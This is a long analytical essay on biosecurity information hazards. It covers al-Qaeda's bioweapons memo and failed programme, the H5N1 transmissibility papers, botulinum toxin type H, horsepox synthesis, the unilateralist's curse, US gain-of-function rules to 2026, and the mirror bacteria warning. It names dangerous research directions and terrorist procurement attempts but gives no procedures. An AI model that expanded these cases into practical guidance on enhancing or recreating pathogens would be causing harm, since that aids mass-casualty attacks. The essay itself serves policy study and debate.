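On 15 April 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, listing important facts from a book he had mostly finished reading. He wrote that the enemy had started thinking about these weapons before the First World War, yet al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by worrying aloud again and again that the weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and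 very hard to defend against. He also repeated a point the two men had already discussed, that hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to start.

The famous sentence is therefore an aside in a set of reading notes. Zawahiri doesn't say who had voiced the concerns, or when. He writes that the warnings made al-Qaeda aware of the weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying they made al-Qaeda want them. He may also have meant chemical weapons, since the 911plus website's excerpt from Peter Bergen's book explains "these" as chemical and biological weapons. And he was encouraging a colleague to pursue a project, so he had a reason to emphasize how much the enemy feared it.

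Readers soon took the sentence to mean more than this. In WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), a radio interview from the week after the Journal's story, the television producer Peter Klein said the sentence had given him chills. Klein had made a report for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on how easy it would be to start a smallpox epidemic. He took the memo to mean that al-Qaeda had never thought of biological weapons until the Western press called them simple. But "the enemy" could as easily have meant government officials, and Klein's own report first aired in October 2000, eighteen months after Zawahiri wrote the memo.

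### How little came of it

Zawahiri and Atef began their chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who collected scientific literature and looked for supplies in Europe. He failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, complained about the lack of money and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

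His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biology. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory in Kandahar, until the American invasion ended the work. Malaysian police arrested him that December. By February 2002, American forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan. Their commander, General Tommy Franks, said that month that they had found signs that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons but no evidence that it had made one.

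Some American officials took the programme more seriously. A Belfer Center report by Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, describes a "sophisticated anthrax project" that Zawahiri ran personally and intended for a mass-casualty attack on the United States. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence analysts believed before the war. But the analysts had known almost nothing then, so almost any discovery would have exceeded their estimate. The commission also acknowledged that some of the reports it used might be unreliable, including one that the group had isolated a biological agent. The declassified captured papers show a real effort to recruit staff for a laboratory and equip it, but no sign that anyone had yet grown a dangerous organism there.

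### Whether warnings create the intent

A warning could make someone want a weapon of mass murder, steer someone who already wants one towards a particular kind, or help them make it. Zawahiri's sentence is often cited as evidence of the first effect, but the order of events makes this doubtful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, releases nerve gas in the Tokyo subway |
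| November 1997 | US Defense Secretary William Cohen warns about anthrax on television |
| 1998 | Bin Laden calls acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty |
| March 1999 | An Arabic newspaper in London reports that bin Laden's followers have biological weapons |
| April 1999 | Zawahiri writes to Atef |
| May 1999 | Al-Qaeda's programme begins |

Pita and Gunaratna think "the enemy" may have been Cohen, who had held up a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan, which would support their view if confirmed.

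George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traces al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's attack instead. If he is right, the group was inspired by a real attack that was already news around the world, and specialists could not have prevented that by keeping quiet. Both explanations may be true. American officials and experts warned much more about bioterrorism after 1995, partly because of Aum Shinrikyo, so the attack could have led to the warnings that then prompted Zawahiri's interest.

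Other evidence suggests that the group's leaders had motives of their own. Harmouch (2026) writes that years before the 2001 attacks, they considered it an obligation to acquire chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a supposed member of al-Qaeda's ruling council. By his account, the group at first valued weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent.

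The March 1999 newspaper report *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999) would, if true, date the group's interest in biology even earlier. It relied on the confessions of defendants before an Egyptian military court. Such confessions are weak evidence, and nothing found in Afghanistan supports them. It is better established that, before Zawahiri wrote his notes, bin Laden had publicly declared that he wanted weapons of mass destruction. The warnings probably turned an existing ambition towards biology rather than creating it.

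Aum Shinrikyo didn't need such warnings. It began its biological work in 1990, after all its candidates lost in a parliamentary election. Most of the American warnings came years later, so those later warnings cannot have inspired the cult. Its motive came from its leader, Shoko Asahara, who was preaching a coming apocalypse. One of his senior followers had studied virology, and some members could read the scientific literature for themselves.

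A single memo also can't show how often warnings have this effect. Cohen spoke on national television, and almost everyone who heard him did nothing. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, among the most inventive armed groups of the period, showed no interest in biological weapons. But historians know about Zawahiri's reaction only because a looter sold a computer to a journalist. Other groups may have reacted the same way and left no record.

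Lewis and colleagues give Japan as a second example. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. They write that the ban showed Japan that Western powers considered the weapons useful, and inspired it to develop its own and use them in the Second World War. Unlike al-Qaeda, Japan had the scientists and money to act on the idea, so the consequences were far worse. But it is hard to see how governments could have avoided this by staying silent, because they can't agree to a public ban without revealing that they take the weapons seriously.

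### Whether warnings improve the choice of method

A warning helps an attacker choose a method only if it leads them to a better one than they would have chosen otherwise, and the warnings led al-Qaeda to a worse one. Zawahiri had learned from his enemies that biological weapons were simple to make, which was false. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg says that public discussion of bioterrorism typically includes misleading claims about how easily people could prepare pathogens. Zawahiri's biological project had a budget of a few thousand dollars, which suggests that he believed such claims. It produced nothing, while other members of al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

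Relying on exaggeration as a decoy would be risky. When Zawahiri's first specialist failed, he found another, and the American invasion stopped the second attempt. A richer group drawn in by the same false claim might have persisted until it succeeded.

The memo therefore supports Expert 5, who wants realistic accounts of how hard these weapons are to make, more than Expert 11, who worries about raising awareness whatever the tone. By Zawahiri's own account, the repeated claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Nobody can know whether he would have lost interest if Cohen had said that they take a skilled team years of work. But officials could have given that warning and still made the case for better defences.

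Published science also influenced al-Qaeda's plans. Zawahiri attached a list of articles and books to his message, and American forces later found 11 books and 21 journal papers at a training camp near Kandahar. Nearly all dated from the 1950s and 1960s. About half of the books were histories or general surveys with little practical use, but some of the other material could have helped a competent microbiologist. Libraries had held that material for decades, so it would still have been available without public warnings in the 1990s. At most, Zawahiri might have had less reason to look for it.

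### Whether publicity adds capability

Terrorism scholars who have studied these failures consider hands-on skill the most important factor. Pita and Gunaratna argue that making a biological weapon takes a team from several disciplines with both tacit and written knowledge. Even the American and Soviet state programmes, which had such teams, had to abandon some lines of research. Pita and Gunaratna also examined the jihadist manuals available online and found that they hardly covered biological agents and gave useless procedures for toxins.

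Aum Shinrikyo is their clearest example. The cult had plenty of money and equipment, and Japanese law protected religious organisations from state interference. Yet the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless vaccine strain, which infected nobody when members sprayed it from a Tokyo building in 1993. The cult also spent three or four years trying and failing to make botulinum toxin, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead.

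In the late 1990s, an American military project made a harmless imitation of anthrax to learn what traces a biological weapons laboratory leaves, so the Defense Department wanted the team to succeed. Eight to ten people worked at the site, many of them with postgraduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work for mistakes. The project showed what skilled people could do under expert supervision. People who think such weapons are easy to make have sometimes cited it, but they understate the team's size and expertise, describing about four people, only one of whom had any training in biology, who bought equipment over the internet.

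Skill is also specific to the task. A former director of a Western biodefence laboratory estimated that capable microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need five years to grow a particular dangerous virus. For a less competent group, his estimate ranged from ten years to never.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are consistent with this. Ivins, the suspect, had worked on anthrax for many years, so he had the experience that Sufaat lacked. He died before trial, so no court tested the case against him.

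The argument from hands-on skill is incomplete because an attacker can try to hire someone who has the skill. Zawahiri recognised this in his first message. According to Pita and Gunaratna, a failure to recruit Pakistani and Indonesian scientists with access to collections of microbes characterised al-Qaeda's programme. After the invasion, Sufaat sought help restarting the work from a relative of the militant leader who had recruited him. The relative worked in the microbiology division of an Indonesian institute, and he refused. A warning with no technical content could still do great harm if it persuaded someone like him to help, or persuaded a wealthy group to keep trying to recruit such people.

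Journalists at the time mainly tried to avoid teaching people how to carry out an attack. Klein told WNYC that he and his colleagues never wanted to broadcast a recipe. An epidemiologist had once shown him a small device, sold in ordinary shops, that an attacker could use, and they had agreed to leave it out of the interview. Klein doubted that anyone could build a weapon from everything the press had published, and he was probably right. But his programme did tell viewers that an attack would be simple, which was the claim Zawahiri had noticed.

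### When silence gives the secret away

Keeping quiet can also attract an enemy's attention. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. In early 1942, Flyorov looked through recent Western journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and almost nothing else on nuclear fission. The leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded, correctly, that their work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

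The Soviet government restarted nuclear research later in 1942, but it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb in 1941. Flyorov also could not learn how to build a bomb from the absence of published papers. The secrecy failed to hide that the Americans and British took the idea seriously, but it kept their results out of the journals, so Soviet agents had to steal them.

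Flyorov and Zawahiri each judged a weapon's value from how their enemies behaved. Anyone with a television could understand Cohen's warning, but only a specialist who knew which physicists should have been publishing would have noticed that they had stopped. A state with its own scientists is therefore more likely than a small group of terrorists to learn something from silence. Silence also reveals less when the subject was never discussed publicly. Nobody will notice if a biologist who has never published on a threat continues to say nothing about it, but people who saw results presented at a conference can easily notice if a journal then withholds the paper.

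## Research papers held back or published: bird flu, botulinum toxin and horsepox

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made bird flu contagious between mammals. He had not yet published the work, and the US government's biosecurity advisers had not reviewed it. Because he had already announced the result, withholding his paper could keep only the method secret.

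### Bird flu: the plan to tell only some people

The virus was H5N1, a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds but rarely among people. By May 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from infected poultry. Virologists did not know whether it could ever adapt to spread between people. Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to find out, both with American government money. Both teams used ferrets as a substitute for people, and each produced a virus that passed through the air between cages. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

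That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US health department, reviewed both manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that members thought health authorities needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus. In December they recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. They also urged the government to set up a secure way to give those details to scientists and officials who needed them.

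The journals were free to ignore this advice. Gottron and Shea (2012) told Congress in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that the health department has no authority over publishers and had failed to sway one over a different paper in 2005. *Science* and *Nature* chose to wait. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause experiments of this kind while governments decided what to do.

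The board wanted to publish the conclusions and share the details only with a small group, but nobody could arrange this in time, partly for legal reasons. According to CTV News, withholding information for security reasons triggers American export controls, so redacting the papers would have made it impossible to share the missing data, even with that group. Dutch export rules were another obstacle.

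A WHO panel of public health and influenza experts met in February and also identified a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries that supply influenza virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of research on those samples. If Western governments restricted the results, some of those countries might stop sending samples, which would make it harder to track which strains were spreading. The panel recommended publishing both papers in full, along with a campaign to explain to the public why the work mattered and how the laboratories had kept it safe.

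The American board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. Before the vote, the authors had clarified their findings, and the members had seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. The majority believed neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the results might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation.

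The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified viruses seemed both contagious and about as harmful as the original strain, so his paper could help someone misuse the work in the near future. They also doubted the promised benefit, because viruses in nature might adapt in other ways and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, attacked the process in a letter that soon leaked. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), he charged that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to change the board's mind. He also called the classified briefing one of the least complete he had ever attended. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the research, replied by letter.

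The vote is also hard to interpret because the choice had narrowed. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect ruled out redaction before the meeting, which left the members with full publication or none. One member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep to its original advice but had concluded that this wasn't feasible. The 12 votes for publication therefore don't show that 12 experts considered the methods safe to print, since some may have thought it slightly worse to suppress the whole paper.

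Even so, the board advised keeping the most dangerous kind of information out of Fouchier's manuscript. He had told the members about further results that it did not include. Osterholm thought the board had merely put off the problem until the next paper.

The health secretary and the head of the NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after the board had asked for redaction. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment, which favoured full publication. They announced that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting those details to chosen readers, although the board was still calling for a way to do this.

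Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an accident to either paper, but that is weak evidence about whether the board was right in December or in March. A skilled group might have used the papers without being discovered, or there may never have been a group both able and willing to try. The dispute made the experiments better known, since few people outside virology would otherwise have heard of two technical papers on bird flu in ferrets.

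### Botulinum toxin: the reason that secrecy kept others from checking

In 2013, American researchers reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, but the researchers found that none of the antitoxins against the seven known types neutralised type H.

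No government board stepped in this time. The researchers themselves asked the journal for permission to publish without the botulinum toxin's genetic sequence, which authors would normally place in a public database. The editors agreed because the sequence could have helped an attacker acquire the toxin, and no antitoxin existed to treat victims.

Leaving information out of the paper was a careful decision by people who stood to gain more prestige from publishing it in full. But as Lewis and colleagues point out, it also sharply limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Other scientists also could not compare the new toxin with the known ones, so they could not test the claim that justified the secrecy.

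The claim turned out to be wrong. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that the toxin was more similar to known types than the first team had reported, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence was then made public because there was no longer a reason to withhold it.

Nobody has measured the harm the delay caused. It cannot have deprived patients of a new antitoxin, because they turned out not to need one. The clearest harm is that doctors and health officials believed for longer than necessary that the toxin was untreatable. Some researchers may also have spent time on a problem that did not exist. If the first team had been right, the harm could have been much worse, because few laboratories would have been able to work on a treatment.

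The correction came from sharing with a limited group, which the bird flu board had wanted but could not arrange. Sharing was easier in the botulinum case because the other laboratories needed bacteria, and the United States already had rules for sending dangerous organisms between registered laboratories. It had no equivalent rules for sharing the withheld parts of a paper.

The case also shows why outsiders may distrust a decision to withhold a result. In a commentary on the later findings, the microbiologist Paul Keim, who was acting chairman of the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, wrote that it is unethical to impede rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. The first team may have had no such motive. But a laboratory that withholds a sequence for safety also gets a head start on its rivals, who can't tell from the outside whether it acted for safety or for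 the head start.

### Mousepox and horsepox: publishing as a warning

In other cases, authors and officials have argued that publication makes people safer. In 2001, an Australian team trying to control wild mice reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. This raised the worry that someone might do the same to smallpox, a related virus that killed about 30% of the people it infected before vaccination campaigns wiped it out.

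The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with showing that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Others thought it brought society only danger. A second group at the same institution said the team could have predicted the result and should never have done the experiment. There were also unconfirmed stories of scientists elsewhere who got alarming results, destroyed their virus stocks and told nobody.

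The horsepox case raised the same fear about smallpox more directly. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, is generally thought to be extinct in nature. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues recreated it from DNA they ordered from a company. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American firm that hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. News of it came out in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the full paper in January 2018.

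The horsepox team defended its work as a step toward a safer smallpox vaccine and as a warning. Older smallpox vaccines can have serious side effects, and one based on horsepox might have had milder ones. Evans also argued that experts had long expected someone to build a virus of this kind. Other scientists had made the much smaller poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002. He thought a demonstration would end doubt about whether someone could bring back smallpox the same way, and that governments would then have to plan for it.

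Critics answered that the world already had stocks of smallpox vaccine, including a newer one with fewer side effects, so the medical benefit was small. The harm could be enormous, they argued, because few people today have any immunity to smallpox. They also complained that the paper collected practical knowledge that someone trying to make smallpox would otherwise have had to work out. Kevin Esvelt used horsepox as an example of an information hazard in his 2018 essay. He blamed the press coverage as well as the paper, because journalists had explained to a wide audience what the experiment meant for smallpox.

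Expert 9 told 80,000 Hours that governments can't fix problems they never hear about, and gave horsepox as an example from direct experience. The expert thought the possibility of someone synthesising smallpox or a related virus was getting too little attention.

That is a good argument for announcing that the experiment had succeeded, but a much weaker one for publishing the method. Governments knew by 2017 that someone had made horsepox, and an official deciding whether to regulate DNA companies would have learned little more from the laboratory procedure. Without the procedure, scientists would have found the claim harder to check, but a few independent experts could have examined the details in confidence.

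The effect of the publicity is also hard to measure. In 2024, the American government issued a framework that required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders, which is the kind of rule that people alarmed by the horsepox paper had wanted. But the framework came six years after the paper, and by then officials were also worried about AI, so the paper was at most part of the reason for it.

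### How the most optimistic person decides

*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. *PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use research concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee may have been right, but authors can submit a rejected paper to other journals, and only one has to accept it for the paper to be published.

This is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 25 laboratories independently discover something that they should keep secret. Each is fairly reliable, with only a 4% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that any one of them stays silent is 96%, so the chance that all 25 do is 0.96 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one publishes. More generally, if *n* people each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes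 it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who could each release it | Chance of a wrongful release if each errs 4% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 5% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 25 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% |

A wrongful release can happen even if none of these people is reckless. With 25 laboratories, keeping the overall risk below 5% would require each to err no more than about once in 500 such decisions. Few people could claim to judge dangerous research that well, particularly when publishing would also help their careers.

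The figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently, but their mistakes are related because virologists read the same journals, train in the same places and hear the same arguments. If all 25 laboratories always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful release would be 4%, the same as for a single laboratory. The real chance is between 4% and 64%, and it rises towards 64% when the people involved come from different countries and professions.

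Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, the philosophers who named the problem, suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, which they call the principle of conformity. The group might discuss the case and vote, or hand the decision to an official body. A scientist who can't safely contact the others can at least consider what most of them would probably decide, and treat their silence as some evidence against publishing.

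If the laboratories' mistakes are independent, a majority vote is very unlikely to approve a wrongful release. Thirteen of the 25 laboratories would have to err at once, and if each has a 4% error rate, the chance of that is far below one in a billion.

Groups can also be wrongly cautious. If every member has a veto, the curse is reversed, and one mistaken objection is enough to block publication. If the 25 laboratories have found something the world needs to know, and each has a 4% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks publication is again 64%.

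Majority voting avoids that problem, but it doesn't correct a bias that most members share. If each of the 25 members has a 60% chance of wrongly opposing a useful paper, a majority will block it about 85% of the time. Such a bias is easy to imagine on a security board, because its members would face severe criticism if a paper they had approved helped an attacker, but hardly any if a paper they had blocked would have led to a better vaccine.

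Anyone who defers to experts must also decide which experts to follow. In early 2012, the American board advised redacting the bird flu papers, while the WHO panel advised publishing them in full. The board's members had been chosen for their knowledge of biosecurity as well as biology, and the panel's for their knowledge of influenza and public health. Each group gave roughly the advice one would expect from its membership. If Osterholm was right about the March meeting, officials can also influence a board's advice by choosing what information its members receive.

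Still, a group that wrongly withholds a paper can publish it later, but a wrongful release is permanent. This favours deferring to the group when the delay will be short, as it was with bird flu. The argument is weaker when secrecy prevents anyone from discovering the mistake. The botulinum researchers followed a cautious rule in good faith, and nobody discovered the mistake until they shared the bacteria with people who could contradict them.

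Voluntary deference also works only if journals and researchers everywhere go along with it. Journal editors agreed in 2003 to screen papers for possible misuse, but Gottron and Shea note that a foreign journal could legally publish a paper that American journals refuse. Researchers can also post their results online themselves. Governments have more control over experiments than over publication, because they pay for so many of the experiments.

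### American rules by late 2026

The NSABB complained in 2012 that it had seen the bird flu research far too late, when the experiments were done and the papers were nearly ready to print. The government issued its first remedy, a new policy, on 29 March, the day the board began its second review. According to *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012), the policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Agencies had to review the research they were funding on them and reduce the risks, if necessary by classifying the work or ending the funding.

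The government issued further policies in 2014 and 2017, and combined them into a single policy in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the combined policy was due to take effect in May 2025. But on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. Two days later, Reason (2025) reports, the NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work. In June it began suspending existing projects.

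The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later, more than ten months late. It replaces the 2024 policy and relies much less on lists of named organisms. Officials now ask what an experiment could lead to, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, infects new species or resists vaccines. The federal government will not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing one of the results listed in the policy and could seriously harm society.

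Scientists can still get federal money for experiments that only might cross the line, but they have to pass several checks first:

- The scientist states in writing whether the work could fall under the policy, and the university certifies the application.
- The scientist and a university committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work from becoming prohibited research.
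- A single national review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

Scientists who find partway through a project that it may fall under the policy must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the policy did not apply to their work.

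The policy is much less strict about publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and say whether their university has reviewed the work. The government suggests that journals consider stricter checks for such manuscripts, but does not require them. Universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and a project's safety plan can include warning a publisher before submission. The policy gives officials no new power to stop a journal from printing a paper, and they rely instead on stopping the most dangerous experiments before there are results to publish.

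The new rules would have made a difference to only one of the section's three main cases. The bird flu teams would almost certainly have lost their federal funding, because they set out to learn whether a deadly virus could become contagious among mammals. The botulinum researchers found their toxin in a patient and did not enhance it, so they and their journal would probably face much the same choice today. The policy lists recreating an extinct pathogen among its prohibited results, which describes the horsepox work, but it would not have stopped that work because a private company paid for it and a Canadian university carried it out.

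The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded research of this kind. For now, universities with federal life-science funding must report such work each year even when someone else pays for it, while institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar checks. The policy exempts most purely computational work, including designing new biological agents with software, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The exemption ends once a scientist proposes to make the agent.

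Researchers disagree about whether this makes the country safer. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears among infectious disease experts that the ban will leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy and, in *Headwinds and harm*, challenges its opponents to name one case in which the dangerous kind of research helped produce a test, drug or vaccine. The bird flu papers don't resolve the disagreement. In 2012, even the board members who voted to publish them said only that the data might improve surveillance, and that scientists would need to do more research to confirm this.

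In early October 2026 the new system was still unfinished. The government had until about 18 October to set up the national review body. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, agencies have 120 days, or until mid-November, to issue their detailed guidance, but the policy's opening section allows 180 days. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the projects the NIH flagged in 2025 remain suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place.

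The policy also rules out federal money for creating mirror organisms, a danger that specialists at first discussed only in private.

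## Mirror bacteria: a private concern made public

Mirror bacteria are the best-documented case of a threat scenario that moved from private discussion to public debate. For about five years, a small but growing group of scientists examined the danger without publishing. In December 2024, 38 of them described it in *Science*, and the group released a 299-page technical report that included its reasons for going public.

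Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or fight it off. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In the *Science* article *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

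### A danger already in print

The basic idea has always been public. Louis Pasteur discovered the handedness of molecules in the 1840s and later wondered what would happen if someone could reverse it in living things. In 1992, a team announced the first mirror-image protein. Two chemists at Purdue University responded with a short letter to *Science*, noting that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by ordinary life if they escaped from a laboratory. In the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) calls the letter the first warning about the risk.

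In 2010, *Wired* ran a story headlined "Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All". The British version, *Building a parallel universe* (2010), described a new ice age as the worst case. Few scientists followed it up. Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who asked *The New York Times* to leave out a pathogen's name, told Ornes that the argument was almost entirely theoretical 20 years ago, because chemists were so far from making anything alive.

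By the late 2010s some scientists were working towards creating actual mirror bacteria. At a US National Science Foundation workshop, synthetic biologists chose them as one of the exciting, risky ideas that the agency should fund. Ornes dates the workshop to February 2019 and puts attendance at about 30. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, dates it to 2018 and quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who remembered 80 or 90 people attending with him. Glass said that none of them thought it was a bad idea. He told Ornes that no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease were there.

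According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the NSF awarded $3 million in 2019 to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China and Germany also paid for major mirror biology projects.

### From one funder's files to 38 authors

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019, a year after Kevin Esvelt published his essay on information hazards, it began funding him to work on biosecurity questions, including how dangerous mirror cells would be. That same year, the American government was paying other scientists to work towards mirror cells. The scientists at the NSF workshop didn't know that Open Philanthropy was funding research into the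 dangers.

Esvelt grew more worried as he read about immunology and how microbes compete, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman found no mistake. He went home to California and put the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, hoping they would find one. None did, and Relman told Ornes that something about the argument was new to each of them.

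Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and other researchers to see whether anyone could make a good case that mirror life was not a threat to humanity. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the NSF grant. She came to believe that the danger was real and was embarrassed that she had not raised it herself.

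Through late 2023 and early 2024 this became a formal investigation. The organisers asked specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first objected that the immune system can make antibodies against any shape. When he looked more closely, he saw that the earlier steps, in which the body detects an invader, depend on handedness. Glass at first thought the idea couldn't be real. Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy took him through the arguments on both sides, and he said he started to feel ill as he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead.

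James Smith, who helped coordinate the group and now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit set up to study and reduce the risk, told 80,000 Hours that this process had persuaded him. He had started out sceptical because most claims that a piece of science will end the world are wrong. But leading immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists had looked for a flaw in the argument and not found one.

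In the second half of 2024, while the group was writing its article and report, members told officials about them. Relman briefed the White House, the National Security Agency and people in the defence community. Others met the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, and Glass said they had also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and funders from Brazil. They reached the Chinese government only indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," he told Ornes. Every page of the accepted manuscript is marked "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation".

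The mirror bacteria group kept all its options open until it went public, including saying nothing, unlike Ron Fouchier, who announced his bird flu result before government advisers had reviewed it.

### Why they published

The scientists acknowledge in the technical report that releasing it would draw attention to something potentially destructive, and that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. They thought release was right in this case for two reasons.

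The first was that well-meaning people would probably build mirror bacteria if nobody warned them. Many academics had long hoped to do it, and several funders had supported work toward it. Nobody could ask them to stop without telling them why. The danger also did not depend on bad intentions, because an accident could do irreversible harm.

The second was that the barriers were still high enough for prevention to work. The scientists estimated that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised suppliers. A malicious group could not do this alone in the near future, so the report would give it very little it could use. The barriers could stay high if legitimate scientists avoided certain critical steps and suppliers watched certain orders. Left alone, they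 would fall as science advanced, which was a reason to start the discussion early.

The second reason depends on a forecast that one of the 38 authors apparently does not share. Most synthetic biologists who work on the question expect mirror bacteria to take 10 to 30 years to create. Smith also mentioned a cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion, which a determined government could afford. But he said people like George Church, a Harvard geneticist and co-author of the *Science* article, think mirror bacteria might be created in the next couple of years. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Church has said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start with published work.

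If Church is right, the report helped malicious readers more than his co-authors believed. But well-meaning scientists would also have been closer to building the organism, so warning them would have been more urgent. His choice to make the remark is harder to defend, because Zawahiri's memo suggests that calling a weapon easy to make can attract attackers. The *Science* article instead stresses that the capability is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

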